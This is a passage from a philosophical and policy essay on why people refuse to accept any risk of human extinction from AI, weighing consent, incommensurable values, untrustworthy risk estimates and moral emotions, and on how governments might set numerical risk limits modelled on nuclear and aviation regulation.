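She can reply by narrowing the premise to large, one-sided risks. Drivers impose small risks on one another, and each gets the same freedom in return. The risk from an AI project would run mostly one way, from a few developers to everyone else, and a 1% risk would be far larger than the risks people already impose. At the present rate of deaths, commercial flights would take more than 500,000 years to give the average person a 1% chance of dying in a crash. The narrower premise therefore supports refusing a 1% risk, but it no longer rules out a one-in-a-billion risk, so it doesn't support refusing at any odds.

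Respect for people's choices can even favour putting a price on risk. In *The value of a statistical life*, Sunstein considers regulations whose costs fall on the people they protect. If those people think the protection isn't worth the money, forcing them to buy it hardly helps them. He finds the question harder when the people who benefit don't bear all of the cost. AI is a similarly hard case, because many of the people at risk would get little of the profit, and we can't infer their willingness to run the risk from a developer's.

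Carla's argument must also account for people with diseases AI might cure, who haven't consented to wait. If everyone has a veto, these people can veto the delay. She could answer that failing to rescue people is different from endangering them, but then she relies on the distinction between acts and omissions that Baron and Sunstein question. Her argument also depends on what counts as consent. One stubborn person presumably can't bind eight billion others, and if a fair worldwide vote approved the gamble, Carla might have to accept it.

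### Putting a price on survival

Dev would still refuse if everyone else consented to the trade, because he thinks survival is not the kind of thing people may trade. The philosopher Joseph Raz has made a similar claim about friendship. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Ruth Chang (2001) explains his argument by imagining a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve.

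Raz says that a real friend would refuse to trade the friendship for money and would be indignant at the suggestion that she might accept. By convention, these reactions are part of what friendship is, so anyone who would take the money has some other kind of relationship. The refusal expresses a high regard for friendship, and Raz thinks it must therefore rest on a belief about how friendship compares with money. She can't believe that friendship is worse than money or equally good. Nor can she believe that friendship is better, because then she should be eager to buy friends, and she isn't. Raz concludes that she must believe the two can't be compared.

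The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies a related view to public policy in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality* (1993). She argues that cost-benefit analysis wrongly treats human life as a mere commodity and ignores its proper role in public life. As Chang explains, Anderson thinks that different goods call for different attitudes, such as love for a mother and friendship for a friend. In Anderson's view, such goods have a status rather than a weight, and they are incomparable because there is no good reason to rank them on a common scale.

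On this view, someone who would trade part of humanity's chance of survival for economic growth does not value humanity as she should. Dev's refusal, and any anger he feels at the offer, would be part of caring about humanity properly.

Chang rejects both arguments. A woman who judges that a friendship is worth more than a dollar can still be a good friend, and we would expect a friend to think so. Incomparability also favours neither side, so it is an odd way to express devotion. Someone may find a career in law and a career in music incomparable without revering either. And a person can refuse both to buy and to sell friends while ranking friendship above money, if she ranks avoiding such deals higher still. Against Anderson, Chang argues that we can compare two things without a common unit and without maximising anything. *What money can't buy* also rejects Raz's argument as it stands,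 but then reconstructs it.

Chang suggests that a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a million dollars, meaning that it is better and would stay better however many dollars we added. This need not be true of every friendship. She doubts that a distant, slightly forced friendship with her butcher would be worth more than a million dollars' worth of goods. Her idea gives Dev a more plausible position than infinite value does. He can say that human survival is better than any amount of wealth without claiming that the two can't be compared.

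But accepting the Australian bargain would not have meant giving up survival for certain. A parent who drives her daughter to a birthday party accepts a tiny risk to the child's life, and nobody thinks she has put a price on her daughter. Raz himself accepts that people may leave a friend behind for a better-paid job far away. In a similar example of Chang's, most people would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for work that exposes them to one. Willingness to run a remote risk is therefore poor evidence that someone does not value what she puts at risk.

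Economists often cite wages to show that people accept such trades. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies in which American workers earned about $61 more a year for facing a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death. Dividing the extra pay by the risk gives $6.1 million per life, a figure that the US Environmental Protection Agency has used. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) disputes that dangerous jobs pay more. If they don't, people may take them because they have no better choice, and the wage studies are weak evidence that anyone has agreed to a price. The objection to Raz still holds, though, because the parent in the car isn't paid.

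Dev can still use Raz's distinction between direct and indirect exchanges. The Australian question described a direct exchange, in which people would accept a stated chance of catastrophe in return for stated benefits. Refusing it may express loyalty to humanity, as refusing the billionaire expresses loyalty to Eve. The same person might later vote for an AI programme with the same odds, just as she might move away from Eve for work. So if Raz is right about what such refusals express, a survey could overstate how many people would oppose the programme.

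Raz adds that an indirect exchange can also be disloyal if the gain is small enough compared with the loss. Someone who left her friends for a slightly larger office on another continent would not have cared much about them. A government that accepted a 1% risk of extinction for slightly faster growth would likewise show little regard for its citizens, but that criticism would hardly apply to a one-in-a-billion risk taken to cure cancer.

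The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two ways that one value can outrank another, both from the philosopher James Griffin. If survival "trumps" wealth, even the smallest improvement in the chance of survival is worth more than any fortune. If the two are "discontinuous", a high enough chance of survival is worth more than any amount of wealth, but improvements beyond that level may not be. For example, someone might insist on being at least 99.9% safe from extinction by AI, but be willing to trade away safety beyond that level. She would refuse a 1% risk for any sum and accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a modest one. She would have trouble explaining why she draws the line at 99.9% and not 99.8%, but people who set speed limits have the same difficulty.

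### A rule for untrustworthy estimates

Ben refused because he didn't believe the odds, and his doubts could justify a general policy of refusal. Estimates of extinction risk are very uncertain, and some come from people who would profit from going ahead and are therefore more likely to underestimate the risk than overestimate it. Outsiders have no reliable way to correct these errors. If all this is true, a government that refuses every gamble of this kind may do better than one that weighs each separately.

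Suppose that extinction would be 50 times as bad as the benefits of an AI project would be good. The project is then worth the risk if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. The developer reports a risk of 1%, so a government that trusts the report approves the project. If the report is accurate, the expected gain, counting the benefits as 1, is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49.

If the true risk is 5%, the government has made an expected loss:

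0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55.

A government that always refuses gains and loses nothing. Let s be the probability that the developer has reported 1% when the truth is 5%. Refusing is better than trusting the report when

1.55 × s > 0.49 × (1 − s),

which is true when s is more than 24%. So if at least one report in four understates the risk this badly, the government does better to ignore the reports and refuse.

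The government might do better still to correct the reported risks. If it knew that a quarter of the reports were wrong, it could calculate an average risk of 2% and refuse this project for that reason, while approving others with much lower risks. But governments seldom know how often developers understate risks, or by how much. Developers who expected a correction could also report even lower numbers to offset it, whereas they would gain nothing by misleading a government that was going to refuse anyway.

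The philosopher Sabine Roeser gives examples of understated risks in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*. Before the Fukushima disaster, people described the probability of a nuclear accident as negligible. In the Dutch town of Barendrecht, experts told worried residents that a plan to store captured carbon dioxide there involved no risks. Roeser thinks enthusiasm for a technology, or the need for funding and prestige, can bias the experts who develop it.

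These examples don't show how often estimates are wrong, and a single accident doesn't prove that an estimate was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Experts can also be more worried than the public, as scientists were about nanotechnology in a study Roeser mentions. The claim that errors are mostly in one direction is plausible, but it needs better evidence.

A fixed rule also blocks good bets. In the example, it gives up about half the value of the benefits whenever the report is accurate. The loss could be much greater if AI would protect humanity from another threat, such as the engineered virus in the earlier example. A government that refused to replace a 3% risk of extinction with a 1% risk would leave humanity in three times as much danger. But refusing would be right if the true risk from the AI were 5%.

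The precautionary principle, which many environmental laws and treaties adopt in some form, has the same weakness. According to Sunstein, one of its main purposes is to recognise the limits of existing knowledge and guard against harms nobody can yet establish. But a government that knows little about the dangers of building AI may know just as little about the dangers of doing without it.

Ben's best reply is that a government can reverse a refusal but not an extinction. If it turns down a good bet this year, it can accept it later, once researchers with nothing to gain have confirmed the odds, though people whom AI could have saved may die in the meantime. His argument justifies refusing while the estimates are untrustworthy, but it gives Dev no reason to keep refusing once they can be trusted.

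### Feelings as evidence

Many people who refuse to risk human survival could not state any of these arguments and just feel that it would be wrong. Roeser thinks such feelings can be a source of moral knowledge. In her view, an emotion involves a judgement as well as a sensation, so feeling guilty partly means believing that one has done something wrong. Indignation and sympathy can make people aware of unfairness, or of risks imposed against someone's will, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. People who are upset about a risk that experts call small may therefore have noticed something the experts missed.

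She draws on research by the psychologist Paul Slovic. He and his colleagues found that ordinary people and experts gave similar estimates of how many deaths various technologies cause each year, but disagreed about how risky those technologies were. Ordinary people also considered whether the risk was voluntary and whether its harms and benefits were fairly shared, so their disagreement with the experts was not simply a mistake about the number of deaths.

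Roeser also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whom brain damage had left unable to feel emotions. They scored as well as before on intelligence tests and still knew in the abstract that lying and killing are wrong. Yet they became inconsiderate, and in a gambling experiment they took major risks that other people found unacceptable. This is evidence that people need emotions to make sensible decisions, but we can't learn from it which emotions to trust.

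In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan makes the more limited claim that emotions help people work out which attitude to a risk fits their own values. If emotion were only a shortcut for people who lack information, it should matter less once they know more. Kahan and his colleagues tested this with nanotechnology. About 80% of their participants knew little or nothing about it, but almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had more influence on the opinions of people who already knew something about the technology, and of those who received information before giving an opinion.

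Kahan doesn't consider the experiment conclusive. It counts against the idea that emotion merely fills gaps in people's knowledge, but we would expect the same result if people used the new information to justify what they already felt.

Emotions have also supported prejudice. Kahan gives the example of patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept much larger risks of surgery. He suggests that their fear expresses disapproval of the people they associate with AIDS. People with different values also fear different things. Egalitarians tend to worry about nuclear power, while individualists worry that gun control will leave them defenceless. In a survey Kahan cites, 87% of those who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding people from owning guns for self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime. This looks like a protected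 value. Many supporters of gun control presumably feel just as strongly, and the two sides can't both be perceiving the moral truth.

This objection is a bigger problem for Roeser than for Kahan, because an emotion can fit a person's values even if those values are bad. Roeser replies that every source of knowledge can mislead, and that people can correct one emotion with another, for instance by sympathising with the possible victims of a technology. She is more wary of fear and disgust than of sympathy, because fear and disgust may reflect a phobia, such as a fear of flying.

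Sympathy may correct moral judgements about extinction poorly because, as Schubert and colleagues suggested, it can draw attention to the immediate victims and away from future generations. It may also lead someone to want AI sooner, if they sympathise with cancer patients, or later, if they sympathise with the people AI might kill.

A feeling is more useful as a clue to a moral reason than as proof that something is wrong. If someone reflects on her anger at the Australian bargain and realises that she objects to the lack of consent, other people can assess that reason for themselves. Her anger then adds nothing to the argument. If she can't find a reason, they can't easily tell whether her anger reflects insight or prejudice.

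Roeser (2021) recommends paying attention to emotions in decisions about AI, including which tasks to leave to humans. Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's feelings as faulty reasoning. This political argument would hold even if the feelings gave people no moral knowledge, so it supports Carla's point about who may decide more than Roeser's claim about knowledge.

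### Is useful outrage a sign of truth?

Tetlock explains moral outrage at someone who would sell votes or organs as a way of defending commitments that the community shares. Fiske and Tetlock argue that taboo trade-offs threaten the way a society organises its relationships, and that people who make them openly seem to disqualify themselves as friends, parents or citizens. Iliev and colleagues likewise accept that sacred values may sometimes work better than weighing costs and benefits. For example, nobody bothers to bribe an official known to refuse every bribe.

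A useful belief can still be false. Villagers who believe that their chief is never wrong may live together peacefully, but he still makes mistakes. Usefulness is more relevant to moral rules, because a rule's effects on people are part of what makes it good or bad. If outrage at vote-selling keeps elections honest, that is a reason to keep the rule against selling votes. But if outrage only holds a group together, it would be just as useful to a group united by a prejudice.

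Communities can learn from experience that selling votes does damage, but they can't learn from human extinction, because nobody would survive it. So a taboo against gambling with human survival can't have lasted because people saw the results of not having one. To show that the taboo is useful, we need an argument, such as Ben's argument about untrustworthy estimates.

### How to tell insight from reflex

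If a refusal comes from moral insight, it should depend on what matters morally and on nothing else. Researchers can test this by changing one thing at a time. The table lists four possible tests and the closest existing experiments, none of which concerned human extinction.

| Test | What insight should look like | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The refusal survives a search for exceptions | Baron and Leshner: 67% to 90% of refusals survived |
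| Side-by-side comparison | The refusal survives when the person sees both choices together | Bartels: people preferred the harmful act that prevented greater harm |
| Accurate information | The refusal changes only if the information bears on the person's reason | Tetlock: 40% of objectors changed their minds about organ sales |
| Who benefits | The refusal doesn't depend on whether the person's own side gains | No clear test |

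How quickly people react is not a good test of whether their moral judgement is sound. Iliev and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the colours of printed words. Those who cared a lot about abortion, whichever side they were on, were slower to name the colour of words related to it. The topic seems to have caught their attention automatically, but an automatic response can still be right, as when a driver brakes for a child.

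Protected values have passed the test of reflection most convincingly, though thinking about a question during an experiment is a weaker test than thinking about it for years. Prejudices can also survive reflection, so passing this test does not show that the refusal is sound.

The evidence on comparisons is less favourable, as Bartels's result suggests. In an experiment that Iliev and colleagues also describe, Sachdeva and Medin asked people to compare a harm with twice as much of it. When they asked whether the smaller harm was *less* wrong, only 38% of the answers from people with protected values were sensitive to quantity. When they asked whether the larger harm was *worse*, 84% were. The two questions mean the same thing, so the people who called a small violation as bad as a large one were probably not expressing a moral insight.

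Other effects of this kind may be less reliable. Baron and Ritov failed to reproduce Bartels and Medin's result with yes-or-no questions in an online experiment. Also, most participants in these studies were students. As Iliev and colleagues point out, a student and a Greenpeace activist may both say that nobody should ever destroy an old forest, yet act very differently.

Tetlock's organ-market experiment comes closest to testing whether information changes people's refusals, but it changed the rules of the market as well as what people knew about it. A fair test for extinction would give people accurate facts about both the risk and the diseases AI might cure. Those facts could make refusals more common, since Schubert and colleagues found that more people considered extinction uniquely bad after reading about humanity's possible long-term future.

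To test whether it matters who benefits, researchers could keep the risk of extinction and the total gain the same, and vary only whether the gain goes to AI companies, to the respondent's own country or to everyone equally. People who object to unfairness should refuse less often when everyone gains. If refusals fall only when the respondent's own country gains, self-interest probably explains them better than principle does. Carla would presumably refuse all three offers, because nobody has consented to any of them. She might change her mind if the researchers added that people everywhere had voted to accept the risk, but Dev would still refuse.

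## What weight should the refusal have in setting limits on AI risk?

Companies are already building more powerful AI, so somebody has to decide how much risk is too much before researchers can tell which refusals come from insight and which from reflex. Nuclear and aviation regulators have made similar decisions for decades. They set numerical risk limits, usually without asking the public to choose the numbers, and require companies to show that they meet those limits.

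### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of a harm, beyond which an activity may not go ahead. The examples in the table come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan).

| Industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per hour of flight |
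| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor per year |
| UK nuclear power | The death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

The American nuclear limits apply to each reactor, so the total risk depends on how many reactors there are. A country with 100 reactors, all at the limit, could expect core damage about once a century.

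Governments set the limits in both industries. Nuclear operators must prove that their plants are safe enough, and regulators inspect the plants and can withdraw their licences.

British regulators sort risks into three bands. A risk above the top line is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. A risk below the bottom line is broadly acceptable. Between the lines, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates most British workplaces, uses similar bands and puts the top line for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year. Operators in the middle band do weigh lives against money, which people with protected values would object to, but the test favours safety, because a measure that costs only slightly more than it is worth must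 still go ahead.

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators can set risk limits by looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, and many now use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept an annual probability of 1 in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require 1 in 100 billion.

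Copying existing risk limits gives no clear answer for human extinction either. If AI killed everyone, each person's risk of dying that way would equal the risk of extinction, so the British top line for individuals would forbid an annual extinction risk above 1 in 10,000. But the top line in the transport rules forbids an accident with 1,000 deaths if its annual probability is above 1 in 10,000, which allows 0.1 expected deaths a year. For an event that killed eight billion people, the same number of expected deaths would mean a limit of 1 in 80 billion a year, eight million times stricter than the limit for individuals.

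### Learning from what people do and what they say

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from people's behaviour (their revealed preferences) how much risk they accept. He compared the death rates of activities such as flying, hunting and skiing with their benefits in dollars. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk if the benefit doubles.

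Almost everyone would bear the risk of extinction from AI involuntarily, so Starr's first finding favours a strict limit. His second finding could cancel this out, because an activity with ten times the benefit would justify 1,000 times the risk. But none of the activities he studied could have killed everyone, so nobody knows whether either pattern would hold for extinction. His method also assumes that people find the risks they live with acceptable, but they may not know about those risks or be able to avoid them.

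In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues studied people's expressed preferences by asking them directly what risks they would accept. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. They judged the present risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power. They also said how many times riskier each could be and still be acceptable, or how many times safer it would have to be.

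They thought most of the present risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption. They would allow more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Like the people in Starr's data, they accepted more risk when it was voluntary. They also accepted more when it was familiar or under a person's control.

The sample was small and unusual, and the question was a poor test for protected values because it asked for answers such as "ten times safer." Dev, who would never risk human survival for any benefit, could not express that refusal as a number. Still, Fischhoff's study shows that ordinary people can give more useful answers than yes or no. Many participants' answers would have supported tighter limits without banning the technology.

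### Who sets the limits on AI?

AI companies mostly set their own limits. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies had begun to use capability thresholds, which describe what an AI system can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A system that crosses one needs extra safeguards. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define these by capability instead of probability.

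Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set their capability thresholds. They argued that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to choose the limit.

This had not happened by February 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reported that companies still relied mainly on capability thresholds. A company can use a capability threshold to identify a system that could help cause a disaster, but not to estimate how likely the disaster is, because that also depends on how many people want to cause one and how well society can defend itself.

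*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 companies. None stated an acceptable level of risk in terms of both probability and severity, and none documented how it had decided what level to accept. Hardly any committed to seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision.

Some of the companies did define severity. xAI's policy mentioned more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's mentioned the death or grave injury of thousands of people. But a limit of 1,000 deaths means little without a probability, since a 1-in-10 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance call for very different precautions. Google DeepMind's policy explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stelling and colleagues judged the companies'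 written policies, not their conduct. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, had helped one of the 12 companies write its policy.

The newer policies of two leading companies have not filled the gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes existential threats in its definition of catastrophic risk. It recommends that developers of sufficiently capable AI make a "strong argument" that, for example, their systems won't make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but it puts no number on "significantly". Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and the company promises to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would pose the danger anyway, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

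Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company's earlier policy implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that implied commitment in February 2026, arguing that less careful competitors would take the lead if it paused alone. They think it is better for the company to admit it would not pause alone than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

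OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it considers the probability and scale of harm and will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the framework's section on accepting risk gives no probability.

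Those laws let the companies choose the number. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they can't relax that level when they want to release a model. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy, so a company with a vague policy is less likely to be fined than one that commits to a figure.

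Economists' models can justify an extinction risk anywhere from about 0.001% to 45%, depending on their assumptions. If a company says only that the benefits outweigh the risks, outsiders can't tell whether it accepts a risk nearer the bottom or the top of this range.

### From a refusal to a number

Suppose a government wanted to base its limit on the Australian survey, in which half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each person has a personal limit, the highest risk they would accept in return for the benefits on offer, and Dev's is zero. Everyone who refused has a personal limit below 1%, so a government limit of 1% would satisfy at most half the population, and the median personal limit is at or below about 1%. The survey can't show how far below. The median could be 0.5% if everyone who refused would have accepted that risk, or zero if they would all have refused any risk.

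Even if the government knew everyone's exact limit, it would still need a rule for combining them. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 accept no risk, 15 accept up to 1 in a million, 16 up to 0.1%, 29 up to 2% and 20 up to 10%. About half (51) would refuse a 1% risk, as in Australia. The table shows the limit each rule would produce.

| Rule | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| Take the average of everyone's limits | 2.6% |
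| Take the median | 0.1% |
| Require a simple majority to accept the risk | 0.1% |
| Require two-thirds to accept it | 1 in a million |
| Give everyone a veto | Zero |

The average risk people accept is higher than 1%, even though most people refuse a 1% risk, because the 20 most permissive people pull it up. The average is also easy to manipulate, since one person who falsely claimed to accept a 100% risk would raise it by about a percentage point.

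The median is harder to manipulate, because someone whose limit is already below it can't lower it by pretending to want zero. If everyone prefers limits closer to their own, the median would also beat any other limit in a vote between the two. But some people may not think this way. A voter who fears that a strict national limit would let more reckless countries take the lead might prefer either a worldwide ban or no limit at all.

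The result of a majority vote on a single proposal depends on the level of risk proposed. In the example, 51 people would vote against a 1% risk, but 65 would vote for a 0.1% risk. Whoever writes the question therefore has a lot of power over the result, as the AI Policy Institute's two questions about a ban showed.

A veto gives the most weight to people who refuse at any odds. A country of millions almost certainly has at least one such person, so giving each of them a veto would amount to a ban. Requiring a two-thirds majority is a compromise that gives cautious people more influence than using the median would, without letting one person decide for everyone.

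The government would also have to say what period the limit covers. A 1% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 1 in 7,500 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of death would be higher than the 1 in 10,000 a year that a British nuclear plant may impose on a member of the public. If the whole 1% risk fell in one year, it would be 100 times the British limit. By that standard, people who refuse a 1% risk are not being unusually cautious, even if the risk is spread over a lifetime.

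Several companies would also have to share the limit. If they released 50 risky AI systems and the risks were independent, keeping the total at 1% would mean limiting each system's risk to about 1 in 5,000. If the government allowed 1% for each system, the total would be about 40%. American rocket launch regulators used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, each of 30 in a million. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same.

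A government also cannot apply the Australian answers to every AI project, because people were judging one offer. Many would presumably accept less risk for a new search engine. The question was also about catastrophe, so a limit on extinction risk should probably be stricter. The survey is good evidence that a 1% risk lacks clear public support, but it is too crude to show what the limit should be.

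### Should the people at risk set the limit?

People who would bear a risk have a strong claim to decide how much of it is acceptable. Carla's argument about consent supports this claim. So does Koessler and colleagues' point that choosing a limit involves judging how much to value human life and future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. An engineer may be able to tell whether a risk is closer to 1% or 5%, but knowing how to build AI doesn't make her an authority on whether 1% is too much.

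*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of work in which developers estimate the risks, independent experts check the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits that society has already chosen. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers and democratic debate.

Any limit on AI risk will reflect somebody's values. At present, those are mostly the values of AI company leaders, who would receive a large share of the profits but bear only a tiny share of the harm. The public also has its own interests, but they are closer to those of everyone at risk.

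A person can say how large a risk from AI she would accept without knowing how large the risk is. This partly answers the objection that the public is badly informed. Americans have given very inconsistent estimates of the risk of extinction, but someone who wrongly believes that the risk is 26% can still sensibly refuse a 1% risk. A more serious problem is that many people struggle with percentages. Someone who is confused about what 1% means might give the same answer at 0.01%. This is a reason to explain the odds better, and perhaps to compare them with familiar risks, before using people's answers.

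Future people can't vote. If we count their lives fully, a benefit that goes only to people alive today justifies almost no risk of extinction, so the present generation's limit could easily be too high. A government could treat the public's limit as a ceiling that concern for future generations could lower but never raise. This would not satisfy people who think future generations would be much better off with AI and would want us to take some risk for it.

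A similar problem arises with people in other countries. If Americans alone set the limit for American companies, about 96% of the people at risk would have no say. A worldwide vote would be fairer but might allow more risk, since Jones's model suggests that poor people have more reason to accept risk in exchange for economic growth.

A strict limit in one country could also move AI development to another. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not promising to pause alone, and it may be right that the least careful developers would set the pace if it did pause. But every company can make this argument about its competitors, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The argument supports seeking rules that bind all developers, but it does little to justify ignoring the public's refusal.

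A literal answer of zero is the hardest to accommodate because no developer or policy could meet that limit. Even a ban on AI would leave some risk, since some people might break it.

However, a government can respect a "never" by prohibiting an action instead of setting a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combined probabilities with fixed requirements. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure may cause loss of life. An aircraft can meet this goal with backups for every vital part, even though several parts could still fail at once. A government could similarly forbid giving an AI system sole control of nuclear weapons, without claiming that this makes nuclear war impossible.

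Such prohibitions suit people whose protected values are rules about what nobody may do. They are less useful for controlling how an AI system behaves. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers don't design today's systems part by part, so they can't offer the firm guarantees that engineers give for simpler machines.

### A limit, a burden of proof or a vote

A binding numerical limit would suit Anna, who refused the Australian bargain only because the risk was too high for the benefits. It would stop companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing their own results, and it would be obvious if anyone weakened it. But the limit would depend on risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues think are still too unreliable to decide alone whether a project goes ahead. They also think a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

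One suggested remedy is to divide a disaster into steps and have a different person estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, the steps might include getting the idea, acquiring the materials and releasing the weapon. No single assessor could then easily adjust the total. But the assessors' errors would also multiply. If five assessors each put the probability of their step at half its true value, the final estimate would be 1/32 of the true probability.

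Putting the burden of proof on the company would help Ben, who doesn't believe the odds he hears. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, and honest experts put the risk from a new system anywhere between 0.1% and 5%. The company could probably release the system if a regulator had to prove it was too dangerous, but would have to wait if it had to prove the system was safe enough, as nuclear operators do. In Noetel's survey, nine in ten Australians said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust, so better evidence might also persuade some people who refuse the risk to accept it.

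Companies could try to meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of security. A burden of proof also needs a standard for how safe is safe enough, because without one regulators could approve almost any system or none.

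A citizens' assembly could help choose the standard. Organisers pick members at random to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, question experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, another subject on which many people have protected values. An assembly on AI could ask people why they refuse the trade-off, explain the odds and see whether they still refuse after hearing from both cancer patients and people who fear extinction.

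If exactly half the public would refuse a 1% risk, an assembly of 100 could easily include anywhere from 40 to 60 people who would, just by chance. The choice of speakers matters too, since a single talk raised the Harvard audience's estimates of the risk. So an assembly is better at uncovering people's reasons than at measuring how many people hold them. Carla could also fairly say that 100 people can't consent for everyone else.

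Legislation answers more of her objection, because voters can remove the politicians who pass it. It can also combine the other methods. A parliament could adapt the British bands by setting an upper limit on the risk of extinction, lower than most citizens will accept, and requiring developers to prove that they are under it. Developers under the limit would still have to reduce the risk until further safety measures became grossly disproportionate to the risk they removed. Someone like Dev would not get the ban he wants, but his refusal would count towards a lower limit, and developers would have to keep working towards the zero risk he asks for.

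This would be a smaller change for European governments than it sounds, because the EU code already requires companies to state in advance what risk they will accept. The main difference would be that a public body chose the limit and could refuse permission to exceed it. The limit would be rough at first, and regulators would have to revise it as estimates improved. They should also publish their reasons for any increase, since the companies that want a higher limit will usually have more money for lobbying than the people who refused the trade-off.

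Even a well-designed national law would not protect a country's citizens from AI built elsewhere. Anthropic says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, with countries harmonising their standards. Governments could begin by agreeing on how to measure the risk and who must prove what, which may be easier than agreeing on a numerical limit.
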